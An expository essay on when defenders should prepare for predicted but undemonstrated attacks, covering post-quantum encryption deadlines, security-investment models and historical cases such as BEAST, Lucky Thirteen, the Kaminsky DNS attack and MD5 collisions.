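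The designer may also choose a protection that does not work, which was one of Fowler's objections to building features early. SIKE was a candidate to replace encryption that future quantum computers could break. In 2022, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE in 62 minutes with an ordinary computer, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* A manufacturer that had built SIKE permanently into its chips would have had to replace them. Making the protection replaceable is often safer, and Fowler's rule allows this sort of early work. The NSA now asks for enough spare memory and processing power to change algorithms later.

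### Recording now, decrypting later

Breaking encryption with a quantum computer is the best example of an attack that may arrive before defenders can finish preparing. Two computers opening an encrypted connection normally use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key. RSA, the best-known public-key method, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is the public key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer find them quickly, and a related version breaks the other public-key methods in common use. Nobody is known to have built such a computer, so this attack has been at the second grade of evidence, argued from a known weakness, for more than thirty years.

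A spy can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once a quantum computer can decrypt it. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives this danger as a reason for replacing the US government's encryption. The victim doesn't notice the copying, and no later update can protect the copies. A defender who waits for a demonstration before replacing encryption therefore exposes any earlier traffic that a spy has kept.

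Digital signatures are less urgent for most systems. They let a computer check who issued a message or a software update and whether anyone has changed it. An attacker can forge one only after the quantum computer exists, so he gains little by recording signatures now. The exceptions are long-lived devices that cannot be updated to check a new kind of signature.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the timing problem to three quantities. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration to new encryption will take, and z the number of years until the attack is possible. An organisation should act now if

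x + y > z

If it starts today, it will send its last message under the old encryption y years from now, and that message must stay secret for another x years. If the machine arrives in less than x + y years, someone can read data that should still be secret.

Earlier changes of this kind can guide estimates of y. NIST says they took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. The table uses 10 years for y and illustrative values for x.

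| Data | x | y | Machine in 5 years | Machine in 15 years | Machine in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login codes | 0 | 10 | 5 years late | 5 years to spare | 20 years to spare |
| Plans for a merger | 3 | 10 | 8 years late | 2 years to spare | 17 years to spare |
| Medical records | 30 | 10 | 35 years late | 25 years late | 10 years late |

The hospital in the last row is late under every forecast, but it still benefits from starting because each year of delay gives an eavesdropper another year of readable records.

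The inequality leaves out both cost and probability. A hospital might put the chance of a suitable machine within 40 years at 60%, and the chance that anyone is storing its traffic at 5%. Its chance of exposure would then be 3%, and it would have to weigh the likely damage against the price of migrating. A foreign ministry can assume somebody is storing its traffic, so it has much more reason to hurry.

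### The deadlines

In August 2024, NIST published its first three post-quantum standards, which specify encryption and signature methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. President Trump's June 2026 order requires American agencies to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and for signatures by the end of 2031. The order excludes national security systems, which follow separate rules.

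In October NIST completed its timetable for retiring the old methods. It will deprecate them after 2030, meaning that anyone still using them must accept the risk, and disallow them after 2035 (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). The 2030 deadline comes just over six years after the first standards, whereas previous transitions took at least ten. NIST says the deadlines "leave little margin" (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026).

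Other governments have chosen similar dates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends finishing initial planning by 2028, moving high-priority systems by 2031 and completing the change by 2035. It kept those dates in December 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Canada is aiming for 2031 and 2035, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, and the EU's plan sets a 2030 deadline for critical infrastructure. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare intend to finish by 2029.

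Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop (*Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*) that 2031 is "too late. Way too late." She pointed to the traffic that adversaries are already collecting.

### How large a machine

The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key has fallen quickly. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so prone to error that engineers must combine many physical qubits to make one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking the key would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney, a researcher at Google, lowered the estimate to fewer than a million physical qubits running for less than a week, according to Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days*.

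Two estimates from 2026 are much lower because they assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for RSA-2048, depending on how much of the calculation runs in parallel. The 10,000 in its title is for a different cipher. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026), Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues estimate 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a French company that develops cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

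Their lowest figure assumes that error, the bit flip, happens to a qubit only about once a century. The company has measured an average of 44 minutes between bit flips, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, so the assumed interval is more than a million times longer than the measured one. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that 45,000 qubits would be enough if bit flips happened about once an hour. Nobody has a working machine of either size. The largest array of qubits, at the California Institute of Technology, holds 6,100 atoms and could not run this calculation.

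The fall from 20 million to about 23,000 therefore reflects both better methods and more optimistic hardware assumptions. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares only estimates with similar hardware assumptions for this reason, and warns that a smaller machine with more demanding parts may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. Under comparable assumptions, the estimate still fell twentyfold in six years, from 20 million to under a million. The algorithm is also still improving. In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to find circuits that need fewer than a billion of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 2.7 billion in the 2019 design.

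### Gutmann's objection

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thinks quantum factoring experiments show almost no progress towards breaking real cryptographic keys. An IBM group factored 15 with a quantum computer in 2001, and others factored 21 in 2012. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) matched the published records with a home computer from 1981, an abacus, and a dog that barked three times to give 3 as a factor of both 15 and 21.

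Some research groups have announced factoring much larger numbers, but they chose numbers that were easy to factor. If two primes are very close together, an old home computer can find them by searching near the square root of their product. Programs that generate real RSA keys avoid such primes. Other groups had an ordinary computer do most of the work before the quantum one started. Schneier (2025), discussing Gutmann's work in *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, says the largest number a quantum computer has legitimately factored is 35. In binary, 15 has four digits and 35 has six. At a rate of two extra digits in 24 years, reaching 2,048 digits would take more than 20,000 years.

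But small factoring records are a poor guide to z. Shor's algorithm needs billions of operations without an error to break a real key, and a machine without error correction can manage only thousands, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out. Until error correction works on a large scale, the records will stay tiny whether a machine that can break a real key is ten years away or a hundred. They are weak evidence, like a quiet year in which the defender had little chance of noticing an attack.

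A more convincing demonstration might also come too late to help. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a first milestone for quantum computers, which is to break a 512-bit version of another public-key method that ordinary computers can already break. They estimate that this would take 6,656 qubits. Breaking RSA-2048 would take only 3.4 times as many, though the qubits must also be far more stable. An organisation that began a ten-year migration when somebody reached the milestone would probably still be migrating when a machine that could break RSA-2048 was ready. An intelligence agency that built such a machine might not announce it.

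Gutmann's critics can also answer that z is harder to estimate than x + y. An organisation can determine x from its own data and estimate y from past migrations, though the range may be wide. For medical records with x + y = 40, delay is justified only if the organisation can be confident that no suitable machine will exist for 40 years. The failure to factor numbers above 35 is not enough reason for that confidence.

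The case for hardening rests on a proven algorithm and several companies' efforts to build the machine, as well as on uncertainty about z. That uncertainty would not be enough by itself, since nobody knows the date of an imaginary attack either. Some of the shortest forecasts come from the companies trying to build the machine, though. Microsoft, which makes quantum chips, expects to be able to build a scalable one by 2029. Gutmann's scepticism is most useful to organisations whose secrets expire quickly and whose systems are easy to update, because their decision depends on z.

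### Doubts about the replacements

Attacks on the new algorithms get better too. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards. A group of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the key sizes in use, the attack takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. It outperforms them only at much larger sizes. The group expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards themselves.

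Both RSA and the new standards have known weaknesses, so organisations can't choose between them by rejecting any system that has one. CIRG recommended continuing the migration because breaking the old methods takes a far smaller quantum computer than this attack does. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. A hybrid of an old method and a new one would stay safe from ordinary computers even if the new one failed as SIKE did, though it would need some extra computation.

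## The case for investing in stages as evidence arrives

A defender who invests in stages starts with inexpensive protections and delays the expensive ones until it knows more. AI companies take this approach in their if-then policies, where they commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Economists and computer scientists have modelled the choice mathematically, and most of their examples are simple enough to work through by hand. Whether staging is worthwhile depends mainly on how soon the defender will learn something useful and how much it can lose in the meantime.

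### What a delay is worth

A company that can delay a purchase has what economists call a real option, the right to invest later without an obligation to do so. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied the idea to computer security in 2003, arguing that a company can be right to hold back part of its security budget until a breach occurs. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues return to the original example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015).

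A company is considering hiring security consultants, who charge a nonrefundable $1 million for the year or any part of it. Their work would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month. The company considers the two equally likely and will learn which is right after one month.

If it hires the consultants at once, it expects to save $120,000 a month on average, or $1.44 million over the year, which leaves $440,000 after the fee. If it waits a month and the figure turns out to be $40,000, it does not hire them, because eleven months of savings would come to only $440,000, less than the $1 million fee. If the figure is $200,000, it hires them and gains $1.2 million after the fee. The average of zero and $1.2 million is $600,000, which is $160,000 more than it expects from hiring at once, so the option to wait is worth $160,000.

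Waiting is worthwhile here because the fee is unrecoverable and the two possible levels of savings are far apart. If the company could cancel after a month and pay only a twelfth of the fee, hiring at once would be worth about $678,000 and there would be no reason to wait. If the savings were either $110,000 or $130,000 a month, the company would hire the consultants in both cases, and waiting a month would lose it $120,000 on average.

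Waiting is better only if the answer comes soon. If the company needed three months to find out, waiting would be worth $400,000, which is less than hiring at once would be worth. The company must also be able to survive the first month. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2017) points out that the wait-and-see approach assumes that the first incident will not be catastrophic. In this example, the advantage of waiting would disappear if there were an extra 1% chance of a $16 million loss in the first month that the consultants would have prevented.

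A defender can't learn from losses to an attack that nobody has carried out, so one who waits must rely on some other warning, such as a laboratory demonstration. Suppose that protection costs $1 million, and that there is a 30% chance of an attack that would cause a $5 million loss without it. Buying now costs $1 million, and never buying costs $1.5 million on average. A defender who waits pays $1 million if a warning arrives in time, loses $5 million if the attack comes first, and pays nothing if there is no attack. If such attacks give warning three times in four, waiting costs $600,000 on average and is the cheapest choice. If they give warning only one time in four, waiting costs $1.2 million on average, so buying now is cheaper.

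Gordon and colleagues argue that companies which share information about breaches have less reason to delay investing, because they can learn from each other's losses. At least one company must still suffer a breach before the others can learn from it. The company in the example would expect to gain $700,000 if it could find out the right figure on the first day, compared with $600,000 if it had to wait a month.

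Companies do seem to wait. Gordon and colleagues studied four companies that had suffered major breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and concluded that companies increase security spending immediately and significantly after a breach. Target announced after its 2013 breach that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-based payment cards. This behaviour fits the theory, but panic or regret about earlier neglect could also explain it. Case studies of breached companies also leave out those that waited and were not breached.

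Waiting can bring a better defence as well as better information. For example, a chip maker that put off choosing post-quantum encryption until 2022 could have avoided SIKE. Chronopoulos and colleagues built a fuller model, in which the cost of attacks fluctuates at random and new protections come out at unpredictable times. In this model, the option to invest is worth more when the cost of attacks is less certain and when a new protection is more likely to appear.

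### The iterated weakest link

In the consulting example, the defender decides whether to buy a single protection. Most defenders have a long list of possible protections and do not know which ones they need. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a model of this situation, first presented in 2009, called the iterated weakest link. The attacker always uses the cheapest threat, as long as he takes more than he spends. If the defender blocks that threat, the attacker moves on to the next cheapest.

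In their example, the defender owns an asset worth $1 million, which earns 5%, or $50,000, a year. Each successful attack takes $25,000. The defender faces 25 threats. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000 to use, the next $16,000, and so on up to $39,000. A defence against any one threat costs $1,000 a year, and each pair of defences adds another $100 because defences interfere with each other.

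With no defences, the owner loses $25,000 every year and keeps the other $25,000. If the owner knows the attacker's costs exactly, the best choice is to defend against the eleven cheapest threats. The twelfth would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the attacker can take, so the attacks stop. The eleven defences cost $11,000, and the 55 pairs among them add $5,500, for a total of $16,500. This spending avoids the $25,000 loss, so the owner's net gain is $8,500, a return of 51.5%.

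Stopping short would be a mistake. Nine defences cost $12,600, but the attacker can still spend $24,000 to use the tenth threat and take $25,000. The owner would be left with $12,400 a year, about half of what it keeps with no defences.

Real defenders have only a rough idea of what each attack costs. Böhme and Moore represent this uncertainty with σ, the standard deviation of the true attack cost around the defender's estimate, in thousands of dollars. When σ is 4, the true cost is within $4,000 of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. The attacker knows the true costs. The table uses Böhme and Moore's figures to compare a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more every year.

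| σ | One chance: defences | Years with an attack | Return on spending | Can add later: defences at the start | Years with an attack | Return on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

A defender with only one chance to invest buys a twelfth defence as a safety margin when there is a little uncertainty, but buys no defences at all when uncertainty is higher (σ = 4). At that level, eleven defences would leave a 79% chance that at least one of the other 14 threats is cheap enough to use. The defender would expect to lose almost $20,000 a year on top of the $16,500 for the defences, which is worse than losing $25,000 a year without any. Buying enough defences to be fairly safe would also cost too much.

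A defender who can add defences later starts with seven, which cost $9,100 a year. Each attack then reveals a threat that was worth using, and the defender closes it. Attacks occur in 15.7% of years, or about four times over the model's 25 years. This defender ends up about $5,500 a year better off than one with no defences.

The defender tolerates those attacks because unnecessary defences are expensive. With ten defences already in place, an unneeded one costs $2,000 a year, or $50,000 over 25 years, while leaving a real threat open costs $25,000 once. At σ = 1, staging gives a slightly higher percentage return than certainty does, but only because the defender spends less. The dollar gain is smaller, at about $8,100 a year compared with $8,500 under certainty.

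British banks had a similar experience with payment cards. When they replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell as expected, but criminals moved faster than the banks had foreseen to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without showing a card. Many banks responded with devices that check PINs for online payments.

The model assumes that the defender has a complete list of threats and a defence ready for each, and is unsure only which threats are worth an attacker's effort. It therefore fits much better when the defender knows of a processor flaw and is unsure whether thieves will ever exploit it than when the defender faces a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

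The model also assumes that the defender can close a vulnerability within a year. If closing it took ten years, as replacing encryption can, the attacker could take $250,000 through the same vulnerability. In that case, even an expensive defence would have been worth buying at the start.

### Costs of changing the system later

Böhme and Moore also tried adding sunk costs, which are unrecoverable sums the defender pays when it changes its defences. At moderate uncertainty, these costs made it best to buy more defences at the start. For instance, if every later change cost $10,000, the four changes in the σ = 4 example would add $40,000, and the defender could avoid some of those changes by buying more protection at the start.

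In the consulting example, the unrecoverable fee was a reason to wait because the company could avoid it altogether if it found that it did not need the consultants. The cost of altering a finished system is instead a reason to act early, since a defender avoids it by including the protection before the system is finished. When both kinds of cost are large, it can make sense to buy only what makes later changes cheap, such as the spare memory and processing power that the NSA wants in new equipment.

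Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, list four conditions under which spending too little at first is rational in the model:

- the defender can add defences later;
- it does not know which threats attackers can exploit most easily;
- a successful attack is not catastrophic;
- changing the defences costs relatively little.

They then extended the model to the period before a program's release, when developers can learn about its weaknesses without waiting for an attack. Design reviews and tests reduce the defender's uncertainty and remove the easiest flaws, so the attacker's costs rise more steeply from one threat to the next. After eight reviews and 24 tests, each threat costs him about $3,600 more than the one before it, instead of $1,000. The first threat costs $15,000 and the fourth costs $25,800, which is more than he can gain by attacking. The defender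 therefore needs only three defences, compared with eleven in the original example.

The size of this saving is uncertain because Heitzenrater and colleagues chose a plausible formula for the effect of reviews and tests instead of measuring it, and assumed that fixing a flaw at the design stage costs a hundredth of what it costs once the program is in use. But their approach suits undemonstrated attacks better than waiting, since the defender gets evidence by paying for research, before anyone has been a victim.

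### A defender who only reacts

The most extreme form of staging is to spend nothing on defending against an attack until someone uses it. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows, as mentioned earlier, that a defender who does this can do nearly as well as one who plans ahead. The result holds for a defender who learns from all past attacks and does not overreact to the latest one.

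In their model, a system is a set of routes between its parts, such as the connection from a web server to a database. An attack follows one or more routes in a row. In each round the defender divides a budget B among the routes, and the attacker sees this division before choosing an attack. Each route has an attack surface w, which measures how hard it is to defend. If the defender spends d on a route, the attacker pays d/w to use it. A web server that runs two programs has a larger surface than one that runs a single program, so the same money protects it less.

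The reactive defender starts without knowing any of the routes and discovers each one when an attack uses it. After every round it does the following:

1. It counts the attacks that have used each known route so far. Call this number n.
2. It gives the route a weight of (1/β)^(n/w), where β is a number between 0 and 1.
3. It divides the budget among the known routes in proportion to their weights.

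Suppose β is 0.8 and the defender knows two routes, each with a surface of 1. If three attacks have used the first and one has used the second, their weights are 1.95 and 1.25, so the first gets 61% of the budget. A smaller β would shift money more abruptly towards the routes attacked most often. Barth and colleagues let β rise towards 1 over successive rounds, so the defender shifts its budget less abruptly as it learns.

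They compare this defender with one who knows the whole system in advance and chooses the best fixed division of the same budget. Both face the same sequence of attacks. The difference between the attacker's average profits per round against the two defenders is the reactive defender's regret. If there are E routes and T rounds, the regret is at most

B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + W) / T

Here ln is the natural logarithm and W is the average of 1/w over all the routes. With 100 routes that each have a surface of 1, ln E is about 4.6 and W is 1. After 100 rounds the regret is at most about 0.21 of the budget, so a company that spends $1 million per round would concede at most about $210,000 more per round to the attacker. After 1,000 rounds the regret is at most about 0.05 of the budget, or about $54,000 per round for the same company.

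The guarantee is weaker early on. After ten rounds, the limit on the average is 1.04 times the budget per round, which guarantees nothing, because when every surface is 1, no division of the budget can cost the attacker more than the whole budget in a round. The limit on the average falls with more rounds, but the limit on the total keeps growing, from about 21 budgets after 100 rounds to about 54 after 1,000. The theorem is therefore most useful to defenders who face many attacks that each do limited damage.

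Reacting to attacks can be better than planning for them when the defender does not know which targets attackers value. If only one of 100 similar targets is valuable to attackers, a defender who plans ahead has to spread the budget evenly and puts 1% on that target. A defender who reacts sees where the attacks go and moves the money there.

The theorem depends on two conditions. The first is that no single attack is catastrophic, because the defender must survive to use what it has learned. Barth and colleagues give stolen credit card numbers as an example of a loss that is regrettable but does not end the business, and they say that reacting is a poor defense against catastrophic attacks. The second condition is that the defender can move its budget freely, for example by reassigning staff from firewalls to databases. Barth and colleagues also assume that the defender can see past attacks,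 which is a third condition in practice.

An online shop that suffers frequent card fraud nearly meets all of these conditions. By contrast, someone may be recording an intelligence service's encrypted traffic to decrypt later with a quantum computer. The service meets none of the conditions because it cannot detect the recording or change its encryption quickly, and the loss of its secrets may do irreparable harm.

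The assumption that each extra dollar makes an attack steadily more expensive is also doubtful for some mitigations. It fits general work such as searching a program for flaws, but not a patch, which either closes a hole or doesn't. Because the algorithm allocates nothing to attack routes that nobody has used, it can't help decide which undemonstrated attacks deserve an exception.

### How much to buy at each stage

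A defender who decides to act before an attack still has to choose how much to do. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies this choice for a company that runs an AI system. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the company decides how much to spend on finding and fixing holes in its system, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for them. The attacker profits only from holes he finds first, and only until the company repairs the damage.

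The model uses these quantities:

- m is the rate at which the company finds and fixes holes, m₀ is its present rate, and κ is the cost of raising the rate by one unit;
- μ is the rate at which it repairs a successful attack, so that an attack lasts 1/μ on average;
- L is the company's loss, and v the attacker's gain, for each unit of time that an attack lasts;
- r is the rate at which one unit of the attacker's effort finds holes, and c is the cost of that effort.

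The attacker gives up once m reaches M = vr / (cμ). If the company's present rate is below M and its repair rate is fixed, its best choice depends on the price κ:

- if κ is at least L / (2μ√(M × m₀)), it should spend nothing more;
- if κ is at most L / (2μM), it should raise m all the way to M and deter the attacker completely;
- if κ lies between these two values, it should spend something but accept that attacks will continue.

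Majumdar and Chavan illustrate the model with m₀, μ, r and c set to 1 and v set to 4, which makes M 4 and the two price limits L/4 and L/8. Suppose the price is 1.5. If L is 4, the company should spend nothing more, and the attacker succeeds half the time. If L is 8, it should raise m from 1 to about 1.8, which reduces the attacker's chance of success to a third. If L is 16, it should raise m to 4, and the attacker gives up.

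The model has only one round, and Majumdar and Chavan leave to future work a repeated version in which the defender learns. But a company can redo the calculation whenever its estimates change. If tests showed that misuse of its AI model would do four times as much damage as the company had thought, it could move from spending nothing extra to full deterrence before anyone had attacked.

A more determined attacker does not always justify more spending. If L is 8 and v rises from 4 to 16, the highest price at which any spending is worthwhile falls to 1. At a price of 1.5, the company should stop paying for extra testing, even though the attacker now succeeds three times in four. As with the one-chance defender in the weakest-link model, enough protection to make a sufficient difference has become too expensive.

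Faster repair may be better value in such cases. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, attacks are very cheap and the company can also pay to raise μ, the repair rate. Its best plan is to spend nothing more on finding holes and to repair damage 2.4 times as fast. Its total cost is then 4.10 in the model's units, compared with 6.57 for a company that can pay only for testing. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from real attacks.

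### When everyone waits

In all of these models, the defender counts only its own losses. In *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) told a committee of the US Congress that a company that invests in security bears all of the cost but receives only part of the benefit, because a network's security depends on everyone who uses it. Waiting can therefore be the right choice for a company even when the delay harms others.

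The mitigation in the earlier example, which avoids half of a $5 million loss, breaks even for the company at a 4% yearly chance of attack. If the attack would also cost customers $5 million and the mitigation would avoid half of that too, the break-even chance for the company and its customers together is 2%. At a 3% chance, waiting saves the company money but leaves it and its customers worse off overall. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their model leaves out such costs to the public and that governments may need to act for this reason.

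Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated this choice in a model with 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers. In each round, every company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever it expects to cost least. Gangs that expect a profit and can afford an attack then attack companies at random. Every ransom gives a gang more money for later attacks.

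Hastings and Sethumadhavan based their model's starting values on published data where they could. Companies spend about 1% of their resources on security, which in the model gives them a 28% chance of repelling an attack. Protection wears off unless a company keeps paying for it.

When companies could choose freely, they lost everything in all 100 runs. Most spent nothing on security in the early rounds, and the average chance of repelling an attack soon fell almost to zero. The gangs took enough money from poorly protected companies to afford attacks on the others. Companies later began to invest more, but too late to avoid ruin.

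When every company had to spend at least 1% of its resources on security each round, attacks succeeded less often, but the gangs survived on small, weak targets and the companies eventually used up their wealth on defence. With a 2% minimum, the average chance of repelling an attack rose above 70% within about ten rounds, before the gangs had accumulated much money. The attacks stopped early enough that the companies spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule. Higher minimums also stopped the attacks but wasted money. Making insurance compulsory hardly changed the outcome.

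Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that each company made the best choice available to it, and that the companies failed because they did not coordinate. But each choice was best only for the coming round. The companies estimated their risk from the share of others that had paid ransoms in the previous round, and did not consider that paying a ransom would finance later attacks. Some of the failure may come from this short-sightedness, which a single company could correct on its own.

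The 2% figure is not a reliable guide for real companies either. In the main version of the simulation, companies earn nothing, so any steady loss eventually ruins them. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let companies' wealth grow by 1% or more per round, growth outpaced the ransoms even though spending on security collapsed. They do not claim that the model is realistic in detail. The model is more persuasive in showing how careless companies can endanger careful ones, because their ransoms fund attacks that the gangs could not otherwise afford.

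Ransomware is also a well-known attack. A spending minimum makes companies buy some protection before they are hit, but it lets them decide whether to spend any of the money on defending against attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

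## How often predicted attacks have arrived, and how much warning they gave

Defenders can wait, harden early or invest in stages. The right choice depends partly on how often predicted attacks have arrived and how long defenders had to prepare. Security engineers usually argue about this from a few famous cases. The table lists six of them, along with the flaws that made administrators rush to update PHP, the language behind most websites, in October 2026. A demonstration here means any working attack, even an expensive one.

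| Weakness | Warning | Fix available | Demonstration | Use in the wild | Warning to demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable initialisation vectors in TLS (BEAST) | 2002 | 2002 | 2011 | None known | 9 years |
| Timing leak in TLS (Lucky Thirteen) | 2006 | 2008 | 2013 | None known | 7 years |
| Fixed source ports in DNS (Kaminsky) | By 2001 | By 2001 | 2008 | 2008 | At least 7 years |
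| MD5 | 1996 | 1995 | 2004 | By 2012 | 8 years |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2002 | 2017 | None known | 12 years |
| 1,024-bit RSA keys | 2005 | Before 2005 | None by December 2026 | None known | 21 years so far |
| PHP memory handling | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 2 years |

In the first six cases, a fix existed within two years of the warning, and usually by the time of the warning. Researchers demonstrated five of the six attacks 7 to 12 years after the warning. As far as anyone knows, real attackers have used only two.

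### Two weaknesses in TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Its older versions usually cut a message into blocks and mixed each block with the encrypted version of the one before, so that identical blocks would not look alike. The first block has no predecessor, so it needs a starting value, called an initialisation vector. TLS 1.0 used the last encrypted block of the previous message as this value, which an eavesdropper has already seen.

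An attacker who knows the starting value and can make the victim's browser send text of his choice can test guesses about an earlier secret block. He picks text that will encrypt to the same result as that block if his guess is right. The cryptographer Bodo Möller described the problem in 2002, but it looked hard to exploit because a guess at a whole 16-byte block has almost no chance of being right. In 2011, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo's BEAST attack got around this by shifting the secret so that only one byte of a block was unknown at a time, which takes at most 256 guesses per byte.

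From 2002, the encryption library OpenSSL included a workaround that sent an empty message before each real one, so that an attacker could not predict the starting value. Some other programs could not handle empty messages, so many applications turned the workaround off. TLS 1.1 fixed the problem in 2006 by giving each message its own starting value, as the slides *Cryptographic analysis of TLS* explain. When BEAST appeared, after nine years of warning, few browsers used TLS 1.1, and many websites switched in a hurry to RC4, an older cipher with serious weaknesses of its own.

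The designers of TLS 1.1 knew that it also contained the second weakness. A receiver removes the padding that fills the last block and then verifies a checksum. If a message with bad padding fails faster than one with good padding, an attacker can learn about the contents by timing the error messages. The standard therefore required programmers to compute the checksum even when the padding was bad. A small time difference would remain, but according to the standard it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". TLS 1.2 repeated this sentence in 2008.

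*Lucky Thirteen* (AlFardan and Paterson, 2013) exploited that timing difference. It is only a few hundred clock cycles, much less than the random variation in network delays, but an attacker can average out the variation by repeating the measurement. Another research team had independently noticed the same leak but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

In the basic attack, an attacker on the same local network as the target needs about 8.4 million connections to recover one 16-byte block. With malicious code running in the victim's browser, the attacker needs about 8,000 connections per byte of a login cookie. AlFardan and Paterson told ordinary users that the attack was not a significant danger in its current form, though they expected attacks to improve. They considered it fully practical against DTLS, a variant of TLS for uses such as voice calls, where an error does not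 end the connection. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013) called even the attack on DTLS only borderline practical.

The designers were therefore wrong about what was possible in a laboratory, but as far as anyone has noticed, criminals have behaved as they expected. TLS 1.2 offered a newer kind of encryption that avoids the leak because it does not depend on padding. But in January 2013 only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported TLS 1.2, and most major browsers did not. The table's third column gives the year in which somebody published a fix, but most people could not use it until much later.

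### Forged DNS answers

A resolver is a server that uses the domain name system (DNS) to look up the numerical addresses of names such as example.com for its users. Resolvers used to accept the first answer that carried the right 16-bit query number, so an attacker could send a flood of forged answers and hope that one matched the right number, out of 65,536 possibilities, before the real answer arrived. If the resolver also sends each query from a random source port, the attacker has to guess both the number and the port, which together have about four billion combinations. Daniel J. Bernstein's DNS software did this by 2001, but most other resolvers kept using a fixed port.

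DNS resolvers seemed to have some protection against forged answers, because a resolver caches a genuine answer for hours or days, and a forger whose answer arrived too late had to wait that long to try again. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. He asked the resolver for one invented name after another in the same domain, which gave him a new chance each time to get a forged answer in before the genuine one. In the forged answers he included a false address for the whole domain's name server.

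Kaminsky told the software makers privately, and on 8 July 2008 they together released patches that randomized source ports. The details leaked on 21 July. Attack code was public within days, and before the end of the month attackers had used the method on an AT&T server in Texas to send people to a fake Google page. Defenders had known about the weakness for at least seven years, but those who waited for the demonstration had about three weeks to install the patch before the first reported attack.

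This is the clearest success in the table for hardening in advance. Bernstein made forgery harder in general, with few drawbacks, even though he did not foresee Kaminsky's trick. People who ran his software had no emergency in July 2008.

### MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Digital signatures cover the fingerprint instead of the file, so someone who can make a collision can have one file signed and substitute the other.

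In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in the core of MD5, then the most popular hash function, and advised moving to alternatives such as SHA-1. A team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced collisions in the full function in 2004. In December 2008 another team used collisions to forge a certificate that would have let it impersonate any secure website. Microsoft warned its customers about MD5 the same day, but one of its own licensing services kept using it to sign certificates. In 2012 investigators discovered Flame, spyware that spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate, apparently in 2010.

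Marc Stevens, one of the researchers behind the 2008 forgery, examined the certificate and found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished collision method. They had their own cryptographers and may not have needed the public demonstration. Public research is therefore an unreliable source of warning for anyone defending against an intelligence agency. It still gave ample notice in this case, since anyone who abandoned MD5 within 13 years of Dobbertin's warning would have been safe from this forgery.

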